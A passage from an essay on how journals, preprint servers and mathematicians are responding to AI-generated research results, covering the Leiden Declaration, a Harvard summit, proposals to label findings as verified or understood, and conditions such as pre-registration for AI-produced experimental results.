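In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The organizers had agreed to this, and they told reviewers that some submissions might come from AI systems but not which ones. One paper scored well enough for acceptance. The company then withdrew it, as arranged beforehand, because researchers had not yet decided whether such papers belong in the scientific record. This was a fair test of the system, and nobody could mistake the paper for an accepted publication. But it is a poor way to release a useful result, because reviewers spend time on a paper that they know may never appear.

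Preprint servers can also limit what they accept. In October 2025 arXiv, the main server for mathematics, physics and computer science, stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its moderators had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and AI had made such articles quick to write. Heidari and Mohseni think journals and conferences will need to limit how many papers each author may submit if people are to keep reviewing them.

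A limit per author would affect an AI company far more than a professor. Under a limit of two papers a month, OpenAI would have needed 30 years to submit its October manuscripts. It would probably have posted them on its own website instead, which AGMAI wants to avoid. A separate repository for machine-generated results, which the Harvard summit supports, would protect the ordinary servers without pushing the company to publish the results on its own site.

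### Who answers for the result

Work on the Leiden Declaration began after a conference in Leiden in September 2025, months before the unit-distance announcement. Sixteen people wrote it, and it appeared on 2 June, shortly after the announcement. The announcement had raised fears that probably helped the declaration find readers, though Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* presents it as a response to those fears. The declaration had just over 130 signatories on the day of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and later had more than 2,600.

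The declaration is stricter about responsibility than AGMAI's advice. Its working group wants human authors alone to answer for the correctness of a published argument and for its citations, whatever tools they used. Authors who can't trace where an idea came from should say so in the paper. Professional organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and might require a human to describe any central argument that a machine produced.

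Nobody could meet these standards for a proof that no person understands. AGMAI's conditions allow such a proof to appear if its status is clearly marked. A company can accept part of the responsibility, as OpenAI did when it vouched for the correctness of its ten August proofs. But readers also need a person who can explain why a particular step works.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed who would do this work at the Harvard summit on 22 and 23 October. They want the profession to stop placing the most value on being first to prove a result, particularly when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort. They also want hiring committees to give credit for clear explanations, new questions and the upkeep of formal libraries. The summit's report suggests that papers cite whichever account of a result will help readers most, so someone who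 explains a machine's proof well could receive many of the citations.

These changes would make AGMAI's funding more effective. A young mathematician who accepted a grant to explain a 200-page machine proof would be taking a risk if hiring committees counted only original theorems.

### Recording what people understand

Heidari and Mohseni propose that science keep track of two kinds of finding. A verified finding is one whose correctness researchers have checked by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They suggest four rules:

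- a paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any person can explain why it holds;
- an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so;
- funders pay people to explain such findings, and institutions give them credit for it;
- this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that affect what people decide to pursue.

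The second rule is the most useful, because without it a theorem that nobody understands may look ordinary once a few papers have cited it. The labels are also easier to enforce than rules about how researchers use AI, because colleagues can ask an author to explain the result, but they can't see whether she consulted a chatbot before forming her own opinion.

The proposal leaves out results that nobody has verified, which include most of the October manuscripts. A complete record would need to cover those too:

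| Result | Verified | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium for mania | Yes, in trials | In part |
| October result on the Riemann zeta function | Yes, in Lean | In part |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, in Lean | Not yet |
| October manuscript without a Lean proof | Not yet | Not yet |

The entries marked "in part" show the main difficulty. Maksym Radziwiłł's half-page version of the zeta argument suggests that one specialist grasps the main idea, but not that the whole field can defend every step. Someone would have to update the entries and settle disagreements about them. A short note naming who can explain which parts of a result would be more informative than a yes or no.

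Heidari and Mohseni allow people to use a verified finding before anyone understands it. In emergencies, they would also let researchers skip the work of understanding altogether if a faster result would save many lives. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the decision would have to be democratic, and the researchers would have to disclose that they skipped this work. The results would then get priority for later explanation.

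Their paper also offers a standard for judging companies. A company supports human understanding when it releases results openly with machine-checkable proofs and pays for people to study them, and impedes it when it releases results faster than the community can examine them or in forms that others can't reproduce. OpenAI's October release supported understanding in some ways and impeded it in others.

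### Conditions for experimental results

Most of AGMAI's conditions would work for a list of new materials or drug candidates. Chemists also need citations, a repository that the company can't alter, and papers readable enough for another laboratory to make the material from the description.

Drug research has no equivalent of formalization, so the company would instead have to supply raw measurements, computer code, records of every experiment and, if possible, test results from an independent laboratory. It should also state what stage each candidate has reached, because a molecule that exists only as a prediction, one that has worked in cells and one that has succeeded in a trial deserve very different degrees of trust. The American rule on labelling drugs with unknown mechanisms is a precedent for such disclosure.

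For predicted materials, the money should go to testing first, and explaining why the successful ones work can come later. A chemist needs equipment and materials to test a compound, while a mathematician can start on a proof with pen and paper. A company that releases 10,000 predicted materials could pay outside laboratories to make 60 of them, chosen at random, to show how reliable the list is.

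Medicine also has a better method than AGMAI's for revealing failures. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient, so a company that dislikes the outcome can't easily hide the trial. AI laboratories could do the same by depositing a list of problems or compounds before running the model. If they feared helping their competitors, they could encrypt the list, as the First Proof organizers did with their answers, and publish the key with the results. They would have to open every list they deposited, including those where the model solved nothing.

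AGMAI's call for release as soon as possible is the condition that applies least well outside mathematics. A list of toxic molecules, unlike a theorem about prime numbers, might help someone poison people. For such results, managed access is safer than an open repository.
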